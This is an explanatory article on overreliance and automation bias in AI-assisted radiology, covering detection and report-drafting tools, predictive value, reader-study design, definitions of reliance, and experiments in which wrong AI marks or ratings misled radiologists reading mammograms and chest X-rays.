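# Overreliance on AI in radiology and other expert work, and whether providers' warnings prevent it

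## How AI is used to read medical images, and what its errors look like

Radiology diagnoses disease from images of the inside of the body, using X-rays, ultrasound, computed tomography (CT, which builds cross-sections from many X-ray views) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Knowable Magazine calls it medicine's "hot spot" for artificial intelligence. Software marks suspicious spots on scans, sorts scans by urgency and drafts reports, while patients ask general chatbots about their own results. These systems are sometimes wrong, and researchers use the term overreliance for cases where people accept a wrong answer when they would have done better without it. Lawyers, other doctors and the public are prone to it too, and AI providers commonly respond with a disclaimer that the output may contain mistakes. Radiology has the most evidence on overreliance and the longest-running argument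 over whether the human is needed at all.

### What a radiologist does with a scan

A doctor who suspects a lung tumour orders a scan, which a radiologist interprets, or "reads". The radiologist compares the new images with any earlier ones, looks for abnormalities, and works out what they mean for this patient. Earlier images help because a shadow that has been unchanged for five years can look identical to one that appeared last month. The radiologist then writes a report that lists the findings and ends with a short conclusion called the impression. Rishi Seth, a radiologist and an officer of the reporting-software company Rad AI, argues that weighing history, symptoms and prior studies is what separates judgement from detection (Seth, in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*).

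Screening is a narrower task. The people scanned have no symptoms, nearly all of them are healthy, and the reader mainly decides whether to call someone back for more tests. In breast screening, the scan is a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Some European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently. Yao and Chae (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that this doubles the labour on examinations that are overwhelmingly negative.

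Breast radiologists record their suspicion on a standard scale, BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System). Its categories run as follows:

- 0: incomplete, the reader needs more images or earlier ones
- 1: negative
- 2: a benign finding
- 3: probably benign, with at most a 2% chance of cancer, usually followed up after a short interval
- 4: suspicious, with a chance anywhere between 2% and 95%, usually leading to biopsy
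- 5: highly suggestive of cancer, 95% or more
- 6: a cancer that biopsy has already confirmed

After screening, a woman whose images are rated 1 or 2 waits until the next round, and one whose images are rated 0 is called back. The scale is also useful to experimenters because it records a reader's opinion as a number, so they can measure how much seeing someone else's rating changes it.

Radiologists make mistakes even without AI. Estimates of their average error rate range from 3% to 5%, which is about 40 million errors a year worldwide, according to Knowable Magazine.

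### The kinds of AI involved

Computer-aided detection (CADe) software puts marks on an image. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) defines it as software that directs a clinician's attention to parts of an image that may reveal an abnormality. The mark might sit on a cluster of tiny calcium deposits on a mammogram, or on a polyp on a CT of the colon. Many older products worked as "second readers". The radiologist read the scan alone, then switched the marks on and looked again. In "concurrent" reading, the marks are available throughout. This saves a second reading, but the radiologist may never form an opinion free of the software's influence.

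Deep learning began to take over this work around 2016. A deep-learning system is a neural network that has learned what disease tends to look like from large numbers of example scans, whereas older software relied on features that engineers chose by hand. It typically produces a score, and a score that passes a threshold triggers a flag. The network does not usually show how it reached the score, so a radiologist who disagrees with it has little to go on except the image. Newer systems are still used to mark spots. In September 2026, DeepHealth announced FDA clearance for a chest X-ray detection product that runs on a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026).

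Scores can also be used for triage. In an emergency department, a triage tool moves a scan with a suspected bleed to the top of the queue, but a radiologist still reads every scan. Screening programmes are considering using AI to decide which scans a radiologist reads at all. Yao and Chae describe a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 past breast examinations, whose researchers propose that AI read first and pass only the high-risk scans to a radiologist, with no human check on the rest. On the old data, this would have cut human reading by roughly 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

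Other systems write part or all of the report. Rad AI's Impressions product composes the conclusion from the radiologist's dictated findings, as Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) explains. Newer systems work from the scan itself. In *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company describes software that uses the current image, earlier images, the patient's history and previous reports to draft a complete report for the radiologist to edit and approve. In the company's pilot study, showing readers the draft cut reporting time by 49%, but the time saved doesn't show whether they spent less time typing or less time examining the scan. Unlike a mark on an image, a draft also covers the parts of the scan that look normal, so its errors can read like ordinary sentences in a report.

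As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI, the kind that composes new text or images, such as draft reports from scans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). It has given several radiology products "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but does not permit sale. A chest X-ray model called Cognita was reportedly the first generative model in radiology to get this status, in March 2026 (Hall, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). Harrison.ai's drafting software followed in November and remains investigational.

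Anyone can also upload an image or paste a report into a general chatbot. Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026) reports that patients now see nearly half of radiology reports before the ordering doctor does, and that they have begun asking AI models to interpret their studies. The chatbot often has much less information than the radiologist had, such as one image from a CT study of hundreds and whatever history the patient thinks to type. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,692 physicians, nearly half said they would never want patients to use AI to interpret radiology or pathology results.

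### How widely radiologists use it

The most reliable figure on AI use comes from Britain, where the Royal College of Radiologists surveys the clinical director of every radiology department and all of them respond. In the 2025 census, published in June 2026, 75% of departments used AI, up from 69% a year earlier. The most common use was finding features of interest on scans (58% of departments), and only 11% used AI to draft reports, according to the College's *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. A department counts as using AI even if it runs only one tool on one kind of scan, so the share of scans on which AI is used could be much lower.

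American figures are less certain. About 47% of 215 Society of Breast Imaging members who answered a survey had adopted AI for cancer detection (AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*), but members interested in AI may have been more likely to answer. Seth estimates that roughly half of US radiologists use AI "in some capacity". Some figures are much higher, such as the 91% Antonopoulos reports for radiologists in one 20-centre network, but a single network is weak evidence about the profession.

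Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, found 1,430 entries on the FDA's list up to the end of 2025, including 331 from that year. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of the entries from 2023 to 2025. These counts are easy to over-read. Each entry is one authorisation, so an updated version of an old product can count again, and Lee and Youn note that authorisation does not mean a product has been adopted.

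### False alarms, misses and what a flag is worth

A yes-or-no reading can report disease that is not there (a false positive) or miss disease that is (a false negative). Four measures describe how often these errors happen, and confusing them causes a lot of trouble.

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader or system correctly flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears. Lowering the threshold for a flag catches more disease but also raises more false alarms. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds in one number, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of sick from healthy.

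When the AI flags an image, a radiologist wants to know how likely the flag is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that have the disease. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared cases that don't have it. Both depend heavily on how common the disease is.

In an illustrative example with round numbers, 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have breast cancer. An AI system with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% would flag 80% of the 60 women with cancer, which is 48, and 5% of the 9,940 women without it, which is 497.

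| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 | 497 | 545 |
| Cleared | 12 | 9,443 | 9,455 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Of the 545 flags, 48 are cancers and the rest are false alarms, so the positive predictive value is about 9%. The system correctly clears 95% of healthy women, but there are so many healthy women that the other 5% far outnumber the cancers it finds. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, told Imaging Technology News that detection and triage tools can in some ways slow radiologists down because sorting through the alarms takes time.

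The AI's errors are harder to catch among the women it cleared. Of 9,455 clearances, 9,443 are right, a negative predictive value of about 99.9%. A radiologist who rechecks them all will open about 788 mammograms for every cancer the AI missed. At a minute each, that is about 13 hours of work per cancer, and probably more, since the radiologist is unlikely to spot every one. Checking a clearance therefore almost never turns up a missed cancer, even though all 12 missed cancers are among the clearances.

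Experience will not correct the habit of skipping the check, either. A radiologist who accepts the AI's clearances without checking them will be right hundreds of times in a row, and a missed cancer may be discovered only months or years later, when a woman finds a lump between screening rounds. A more accurate AI also weakens the incentive to check. If its sensitivity rose to 95%, it would miss only 3 cancers, a large gain for patients, but the radiologist would have to recheck about 3,150 clearances to find one.

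Radiologists still have reason to check what the software clears, because humans and machines tend to miss different things. Langlotz gave Knowable Magazine the hypothetical example of a tool that finds 95% of lung nodules, while radiologists find 90%, including some of the 5% the tool misses. If the two sets of misses were unrelated, only one nodule in 200 would escape both. In practice, a faint nodule is probably hard for everybody to find, so the real gain would be smaller. There is also no gain unless radiologists keep looking where the software marked nothing, and automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over one's own judgement, makes them less likely to do so.

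AI errors can also look odd to a human. Nina Kottler, a medical AI officer at the radiology company Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told the same magazine that a "silly" false positive can lead a radiologist to write off an otherwise reliable tool. Errors may also be concentrated in certain kinds of scans. Kottler gave the example of a tool that is wrong on 30% of scans in which the patient moved. An average accuracy of 95% doesn't show this, so a radiologist who knows only the average will trust the tool too much on blurred scans and too little on sharp ones.

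### How a reader study works

Most of what researchers know about radiologists and AI comes from reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of images under different conditions, typically with and without AI. The FDA guidance describes how companies should run these studies, and academic studies follow a similar design.

The researchers first collect old scans and "enrich" the set with diseased cases. Without enrichment, at 6 cancers per 1,000 women, they would need nearly 17,000 mammograms to include 100 cancers, and every reader would have to read them all. Next they need a reference standard, the best available answer to whether each patient had the disease. This may be a biopsy, a later scan or the verdict of a panel of experts, who should not also serve as readers in the study. The standard can be wrong, for instance when nobody followed up a patient who seemed healthy.

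In a cross-over design, each reader interprets half the cases with AI and half without, then switches the two halves after a break. This break, called a washout period, is meant to let readers forget the images, and the FDA recommends at least four weeks. The alternative is to read each case alone and then immediately again with AI. That is quicker and involves less random variation, but readers who know that help is coming may put less effort into the unaided attempt, which would make the AI seem more helpful than it is.

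These studies isolate the effect of AI on a reader well, but they are less good at reproducing routine hospital work. Readers know that no patient's care depends on their answer, and they may notice that disease is unusually common and adjust to it. Enrichment also changes how often the AI's answers are right. If the system from the screening example read scans from 100 women with cancer and 100 healthy women, 94% of its flags would be right, but about one in six of its clearances would miss a cancer, compared with one in 788 in the clinic. Readers who see wrong clearances that often have good reason to stay alert, so a reader study could understate how much vigilance fades over months of correct ones. The absence of a real patient could bias the result the other way by making readers less careful.

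Experiments on overreliance add a further distortion. The FDA advises companies not to choose extra cases based on how the device performs on them, but researchers studying what happens when AI is wrong often have to supply wrong answers deliberately, at a rate no hospital would tolerate. These experiments show how readers respond to a given error, but the number of patients harmed also depends on how often that error occurs. A randomised trial in working clinics can measure both, but it may need an impractically large number of patients when the disease is rare, so the FDA treats the enriched reader study as a possible substitute.

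## What counts as overreliance

*Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, uses the common definition of overreliance, in which people overrely when they accept incorrect outputs and underrely when they ignore correct ones. The definition given earlier is stricter because it also requires that the user could have done better without the AI. If a radiologist accepts the software's failure to flag a faint fracture but would have missed it anyway, only the common definition counts this as overreliance. The stricter definition is better for measuring harm because it leaves out errors that the AI did not cause.

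### Where the vocabulary comes from

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse means overreliance, which can lead people to monitor a system poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse means neglecting automation that could have helped. They blamed it largely on false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the problem is. A screening tool whose flags are wrong nine times in ten, like the one in the breast cancer example above, encourages disuse. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a job without regard for the people left supervising it, and it can cause misuse. If a hospital buys AI and then halves the time allowed per scan, the hospital is partly responsible for the resulting overreliance.

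The term "automation bias" comes from research on aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Mosier and colleagues defined it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition that *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a discussion of hiring software. A user with this bias treats the machine's answer as a reason to stop looking. The bias can produce overreliance, but it causes no error when the machine is right.

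Mosier and colleagues' definition covers two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they follow wrong advice, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless shadow has made a commission error. One who misses a tumour because the software marked nothing on the scan has made an omission error. Commission errors can also lead to missed cancers, because some systems give every scan an explicit rating, and a radiologist who agrees when the AI rates a cancer BI-RADS 2 (benign) has followed wrong advice. Automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*.

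Complacency means that the user stops watching the system closely enough to notice its mistakes. Researchers mostly treated it as a separate problem from automation bias until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the studies of both and proposed a single model based on attention. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people in a clinic are least likely to catch an error when the system has usually been reliable, they are juggling several tasks and their shift is nearly over. A 2012 systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt covers how often automation bias occurs, what influences it and what reduces it.

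### Trust, anchoring and deskilling

Reliance is a behaviour and can differ from trust, which is an attitude. A radiologist may distrust a tool and still sign its draft reports because they have no time to write new ones. Another may trust a tool mainly because it tends to agree with them. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, 20 of which also collected subjective ratings such as trust or confidence. They concluded that such ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI in the right cases. Radiologists' scepticism about AI in a survey is therefore weak evidence that they check its output.

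Anchoring is the pull of a first value on a later judgement. Suppose a radiologist who would have rated a mammogram 2 sees an AI rating of 4 and settles on 3. The radiologist has rejected the AI's answer but still moved halfway towards it, and the patient may now face a follow-up scan. A study that recorded only whether readers accepted the AI's rating would miss this. A colleague's note can have the same effect. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists anchoring on the first suggestion among the mental shortcuts that slow, deliberate thinking can counteract.

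Deskilling is the loss of unaided ability after a period of working with AI. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at finding tumours without AI within months of its introduction. Under the strict definition, deskilling can reduce measured overreliance even as patients become less safe, because users who have lost skill could have caught fewer of the AI's errors on their own. To detect this, researchers need to know how well users performed before AI was introduced.

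### Measuring reliance when the user and the AI disagree

How often users agree with AI reveals little, because most agreement happens when both are right. The informative cases are those in which they would have given different answers. To find them, most experiments have people answer each case alone and then again with AI. Two measures follow:

- **A** is the share of right AI answers that the user adopts, out of the cases where the user was initially wrong.
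- **R** is the share of wrong AI answers that the user resists, out of the cases where the user was initially right.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both, called relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. A user with a low A underrelies, and a user with a low R overrelies in the strict sense. In Raees and Papangelis's review, ten experiments took this approach, ten used the common definition, and two used a third scheme that also labels cases where the user and the AI were both right or both wrong.

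Combining the two measures into one score can hide what changed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, but there was no sign that they helped people spot its mistakes.

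Suppose a radiologist and an AI system each give a yes-or-no answer on the same 100 scans. Both are right on 75, only the AI is right on 15, only the radiologist is right on 5, and neither is right on 5. Alone, the radiologist scores 80 and the AI scores 90. They agree on 80 scans, including the five they both get wrong. If the radiologist keeps the shared answer on those 80, the final score depends on the 20 where they disagree.

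| What the radiologist does | Right AI answers adopted | Wrong AI answers resisted | Disagreements in which the radiologist follows the AI | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 20 | 80 |
| Follows the AI blindly | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 20 of 20 | 90 |
| Checks well | 12 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 13 of 20 | 91 |
| Checks poorly | 12 of 15 | 2 of 5 | 15 of 20 | 89 |
| Always picks the right answer | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 15 of 20 | 95 |

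A depends heavily on the denominator. Passi and colleagues describe a version that counts agreement with every correct AI output, including those the user had already got right. By that measure, the radiologist who checks well adopts 87 of 90 correct answers, or 97%, mostly because of the 75 easy scans. The stricter A, which leaves out answers the radiologist had already got right, is 12 of 15, or 80%.

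### When a human check helps

The final score is 75 + 15A + 5R. Since the AI scores 90 alone, a human check improves on it only if

5R > 15(1 − A).

The left side is the number of AI errors the radiologist corrects, and the right side is the number of correct AI answers the radiologist overrules. If A is 80%, the radiologist overrules three correct answers and must correct at least four of the five errors to do better than the AI. If A falls to two thirds, a radiologist who corrects all five errors only ties with the AI.

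A better AI makes this harder. Suppose the AI scores 96, so that only the AI is right on 18 scans and only the radiologist is right on 2. A radiologist who corrects the AI on both of those scans will do better than the AI alone only if she wrongly overrules it at most once. People can usefully check a much more accurate system, but they need to be very selective about when they overrule it.

The condition treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine. Suppose the five scans that only the radiologist gets right show cancers, and the 15 that only the AI gets right are of healthy people whom the radiologist would have recalled. The radiologist who checks poorly scores 89, below the AI alone, but catches two cancers that the AI missed and recalls three healthy people needlessly. Most patients would probably accept those three recalls to have the two cancers found.

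Overreliance also depends on which cases a person follows the AI in, as well as how often. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when the person and the AI disagree, and overreliance as a level higher than that of an ideal decision-maker with the same information. If the scans contain enough information to settle all 20 disagreements, the ideal decision-maker follows the AI in 15 of them. The radiologist who checks poorly also follows it 15 times, but in the wrong cases, which the paper calls discrimination loss.

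The radiologist who checks well follows the AI in 13 of 20 disagreements, which is slightly too few. The highest possible score when following it 13 times is 93, so two of the four points lost come from following the AI too rarely and two from choosing the wrong cases. Both radiologists need to get better at recognising which answers are wrong, and telling them to trust the AI less would not fix that.

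The same distinction explains an apparent contradiction in earlier experiments. People working with AI often scored below the AI alone, which suggests that they followed it too little, but researchers traced most of the loss to people accepting its wrong answers, a sign of following it too much. According to Guo and colleagues, the contradiction arises because the usual definition doesn't distinguish between how much people rely on AI and how well they tell its good answers from its bad ones.

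### Can it be rational to defer?

The radiologist who follows the AI blindly gets 90 scans right instead of 80. Doing so corrects 15 answers the radiologist would have gotten wrong alone, but adds five errors that an unaided reading would have avoided. The strict definition counts all five as overreliance. But if following the AI raises average accuracy, accepting one of those wrong answers was not obviously a fault.

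Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that reliance should not be judged by how each case turns out. Nobody can apply that standard until the result is known, and they ask whether seeing the best doctor in the world was inappropriate just because the outcome was unlucky. The standard can also give opposite results for identical decisions. Suppose two loan applicants look identical on paper, the AI predicts that both will repay, and a bank officer accepts both predictions. If one applicant repays and the other defaults, the officer's reliance counts as appropriate for the first and inappropriate for the second.

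They prefer to judge the strategy, and consider reliance appropriate if people accept the AI's answer when they can expect it to be better than their own. In their most extreme example, the human is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who follows that AI chooses sensibly even when the AI is wrong.

On the opposing view, overreliance depends on how the person reached the answer. A radiologist who signs off the AI's answer without examining the scan shows automation bias by Mosier and colleagues' definition, whether or not the answer is right. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, likewise describes the bias as accepting recommendations without critical evaluation, even when independent judgement would have been correct. A patient whose plainly visible tumour was missed has a legitimate complaint, however much the radiologist's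 average performance has improved.

Much of this dispute is about what information the radiologist should use to form an expectation. If the AI's past accuracy is the only information, the radiologist does best by following the AI every time, and the score can't rise above 90. Fok and Weld point out that people can often do better by looking at the case itself. Experienced photographers, for example, leave the camera's exposure on automatic but override it in snow, where it tends to go wrong. People can also consider which kind of error an AI tends to make. If it rarely raises false alarms, they can accept its positive results and scrutinise its negative ones.

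Suppose 5 of the 20 disagreements involve scans blurred by movement. The AI is right on only 1 of those 5, but on 14 of the 15 sharp scans. A radiologist who follows the AI on sharp scans and overrules it on blurred ones scores 93. Accepting the AI's answer on a blurred scan is therefore a mistake on either view, because the radiologist could see the blur and had reason to expect the AI to fail.

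The views still conflict when looking would not help. If nothing in the scan or the radiologist's own reading indicates when the AI is wrong, the ideal decision-maker follows it in all 20 disagreements, and overreliance in Guo and colleagues' sense is impossible. Signing without looking then does no harm on average and leaves more time for other patients. But radiologists may wrongly believe they are in this position, and Fok and Weld acknowledge that performance may drop if people misjudge their own accuracy relative to the AI's. A radiologist who has stopped reading independently also has little chance of noticing if the software starts to fail, for instance after the hospital installs a new scanner.

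Accepting a wrong answer therefore seems to be a fault when the evidence the radiologist had, or could have obtained with reasonable effort, pointed against it. Researchers can rarely observe this in experiments, so they count outcomes instead. A low R means that the user is accepting errors they had initially avoided, but it does not mean that they were careless.

### When the answer key is in doubt

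All these measures require someone to know which answers were right. They also usually treat an answer as wholly right or wholly wrong, but Passi and colleagues note that generative AI often produces answers that are partly right and partly wrong. A radiologist might correctly accept eleven sentences of an AI-drafted report and overlook an invented finding in the twelfth. Researchers would have to score each finding separately to measure that.

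Medical answer keys often consist of expert opinion, and experts disagree. Gitau gives the example of the percentage of plasma cells in bone marrow, which helps determine whether a patient has myeloma, a blood cancer. Specialists can disagree about whether a borderline cell is a plasma cell, and researchers who settle such cases by majority vote hide that disagreement. An AI with 94% accuracy on the resulting answer key matches one group's majority opinion 94% of the time, which is a weaker achievement than being right about the disease.

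Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested how much the choice of answer key affects measured reliance. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once with AI and once without, 28 days apart. In the AI session, students gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's and could then change it. The X-rays came from a public collection whose labels run from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe). The researchers left out images labelled 1, the doubtful grade, and chose the 50 so that the AI was wrong on 15 of them according to the collection's labels.

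A radiologist and two trainees then graded the same images without seeing those labels. They placed 23 of the 50 in the doubtful grade and found osteoarthritis in 5 of the 25 knees that the collection labelled healthy.

Measured against the original labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with AI, a statistically significant gain. Measured against the panel's grades, on the 27 images that were not doubtful, it rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Dropping the doubtful images mattered more than changing the labels, because the gain on those 27 images was not significant by the original labels either. The AI seemed most helpful on the images that the experts could not classify. It had been trained on labels from the same collection, and it moved students' answers towards those labels.

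Measured overreliance fell from 15.6% of AI-assisted judgements to 7.8%. Leaving out the doubtful images lowered it to 11.4%, and the panel's new labels accounted for the rest of the drop. On three images, the panel agreed with the AI that the knee was diseased, so 101 judgements stopped counting as overreliance. But on two others, the panel found disease that the AI had missed, so 51 judgements changed from appropriate reliance to overreliance.

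The type of error also depended on how the researchers scored the doubtful images, even though the students' answers stayed the same. When those images were excluded, every case of overreliance was a missed diagnosis, because the AI had raised no false alarms on the remaining 27 images for students to accept. When doubtful knees were counted as healthy, 247 of the 354 cases of overreliance were false alarms, whereas all 533 cases were missed diagnoses when those knees were counted as diseased.

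These figures use the common definition of overreliance, which includes errors that students had already made before seeing the AI's answer. Because the students answered alone first, a stricter definition can count only the cases where they switched from a right answer to a wrong one. This lowers the count from about 400 to 59 (about 85%) by the original labels, and from about 107 to 40 (more than 60%) by the panel's grades.

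The panel's grades are not necessarily closer to the truth than the collection's. The panelists agreed with one another only slightly better than chance on the five-grade scale, and they tended to give higher grades. The students had no medical training, and the researchers deliberately used a mediocre AI, so the percentages should not be applied to radiologists. The scoring problem could affect any study that relies on expert opinion, though it should matter less where a biopsy can settle the diagnosis. Baltay and colleagues recommend that researchers report how often their experts disagreed, how they handled doubtful cases, and how much of the overreliance was false alarms and how much was missed disease.

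## What happens when AI gives radiologists a wrong answer

The first experiments on this question used older computer-aided detection (CAD) software. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) compared readers who interpreted mammograms with the software's marks to a separate group who interpreted them without. Readers without CAD recognised 46% of the cancers that the software had failed to mark, while readers with it recognised 21%, according to Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023). The readers with CAD seem to have taken the missing mark as a sign that the breast was healthy, although some of the gap may reflect a difference in skill between the two groups.

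In an earlier British trial, the software made no difference to detection overall. According to AuntMinnieEurope, Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed that trial and found both helpful and harmful effects, depending on how sensitive the reader was and how difficult the case was.

American clinics widely adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) after the FDA approved it in 1998. Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied screening at 43 facilities, seven of which used CAD. With CAD, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. Biopsies rose by 19.7%, and the cancer detection rate did not change (Contemporary OB/GYN). A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms found a much smaller drop in specificity, from 91.9% to 91.4%, or about five more false alarms per 1,000, and no change in sensitivity (NEJM Clinician).

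Clinic-level figures like these can't show how a radiologist responded to a particular mark, but they help explain why some radiologists were sceptical of AI from the start. A senior radiologist who advised on a later mammography experiment, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, warned that many colleagues had had bad experiences with CAD and might distrust AI as a result.

### Wrong ratings and labels

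*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on wrong AI advice. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, and each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from a new AI system. The system was simulated. Its first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

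The table shows how often each group gave the correct rating. The experience figures come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) and Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Group | Average experience | Average time reading mammograms | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
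|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 2.8 years | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 5.4 years | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 15.2 years | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right, so experience mattered only when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. Diagnostic Imaging reports that they gave the AI's accuracy a median score of 9 out of 10 and their own rating skills a 2. Deferring to the AI therefore probably seemed sensible to them.

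The 60-point gap in the table between inexperienced radiologists' accuracy with correct and wrong advice probably includes a gain from correct advice as well as a loss from wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues did not have anyone read the mammograms without AI, so we cannot separate the two effects. The two accuracy columns also come from different images. If an inexperienced radiologist would have been right 60% of the time alone, correct advice added 20 points and wrong advice took away 40. Without an unaided reading, the study also cannot measure overreliance in the strict sense.

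The scoring was also strict. It counted a change from a correct 2 to a 3 as just as wrong as a change to a 5, though the patient's next steps would be very different. Still, it is unlikely that the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were so hard that the same readers would have scored 20% on them without those suggestions.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* criticises the experiment because the AI was simulated, the readings had no clinical consequences, and the AI made 12 errors in 40 cases, far more than a system in clinical use would. The simulation seems the least serious problem, since the radiologists believed the AI was real. The high error rate matters more because it may have kept them more alert than they would be in a clinic. The percentages are also weak evidence about harm in routine screening.

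In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues compared radiologists' readings with and without AI, which Dratsch and colleagues had not done. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, a simulated AI labelled each X-ray "normal" or "abnormal", and its labels were wrong for four patients with cancer and eight without.

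The AI labeled four cancers as normal. The radiologists missed these cancers 2.7% of the time without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% of the time with the wrong label, depending on how the researchers presented the AI's results. The same radiologists had nearly always caught them alone, so most of the extra misses fit the strict definition of overreliance. For the eight healthy patients, the false-alarm rate rose from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%. The radiologists had wanted a CT for about half of these patients without AI, so the AI strengthened a tendency they already had.

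The sample was very small. The researchers excluded one of the six radiologists, who had suspected the real purpose of the experiment, which left 20 readings of the four cancers in each session. The 95% confidence interval for the 33.0% figure runs from 21.5% to 46.9%. The readers also had only a frontal X-ray and no patient history, so they had less evidence to contradict the AI than they would in a hospital.

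In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021), physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that their diagnostic accuracy suffered to a similar extent under both labels. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to accept advice when unsure.

### Cancers the AI leaves unmarked

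Many commercial systems mark only the suspicious areas of an image, as the older CAD did. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested one of these systems, made by Lunit, on ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years in the job. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then the same 60 with it six weeks later, while cameras tracked their eyes. The journal *Radiology* published the full study in July 2026.

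The researchers had deliberately included many cases that the AI had read incorrectly. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put false marks on 14 of the 20 healthy cases. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI (ten of the 14) to 39% with it (five or six).

The fall is 32 percentage points, or about 45% of the cancers the typical reader had found alone. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, calls it a "32 percent" difference, which understates it.

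Readers were more accurate on healthy cases when they saw the AI's false marks, the opposite of what automation bias would predict. Median specificity on those 14 cases rose from 21% to 39%, so the typical reader cleared three of them alone and five or six with AI. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI marked three areas on a healthy woman's mammogram and gave them suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall her when reading alone, but only two did after seeing the marks.

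Low scores like these may have reassured readers. A reader worried about a shadow could take a score of 10 as evidence that it was harmless, even though the software counted the mark as a positive finding. Readers may also have dismissed suspicious areas that the AI had not marked. A Swedish experiment, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found a similar pattern, with sensitivity 7% lower and specificity 28% higher when readers had AI support. In both experiments, readers with AI were more willing to clear cases, so they recalled fewer healthy women but missed more cancers.

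The eye-tracking data count against another possible explanation for the British results, which is that readers became less inclined to recall women for a reason unrelated to AI, such as boredom with the test. The unaided session always came first, so such a change could have affected the results. But according to the study, which Hall quotes, readers' gaze changed only on cases where the AI was wrong, whereas boredom should have affected the other cases too.

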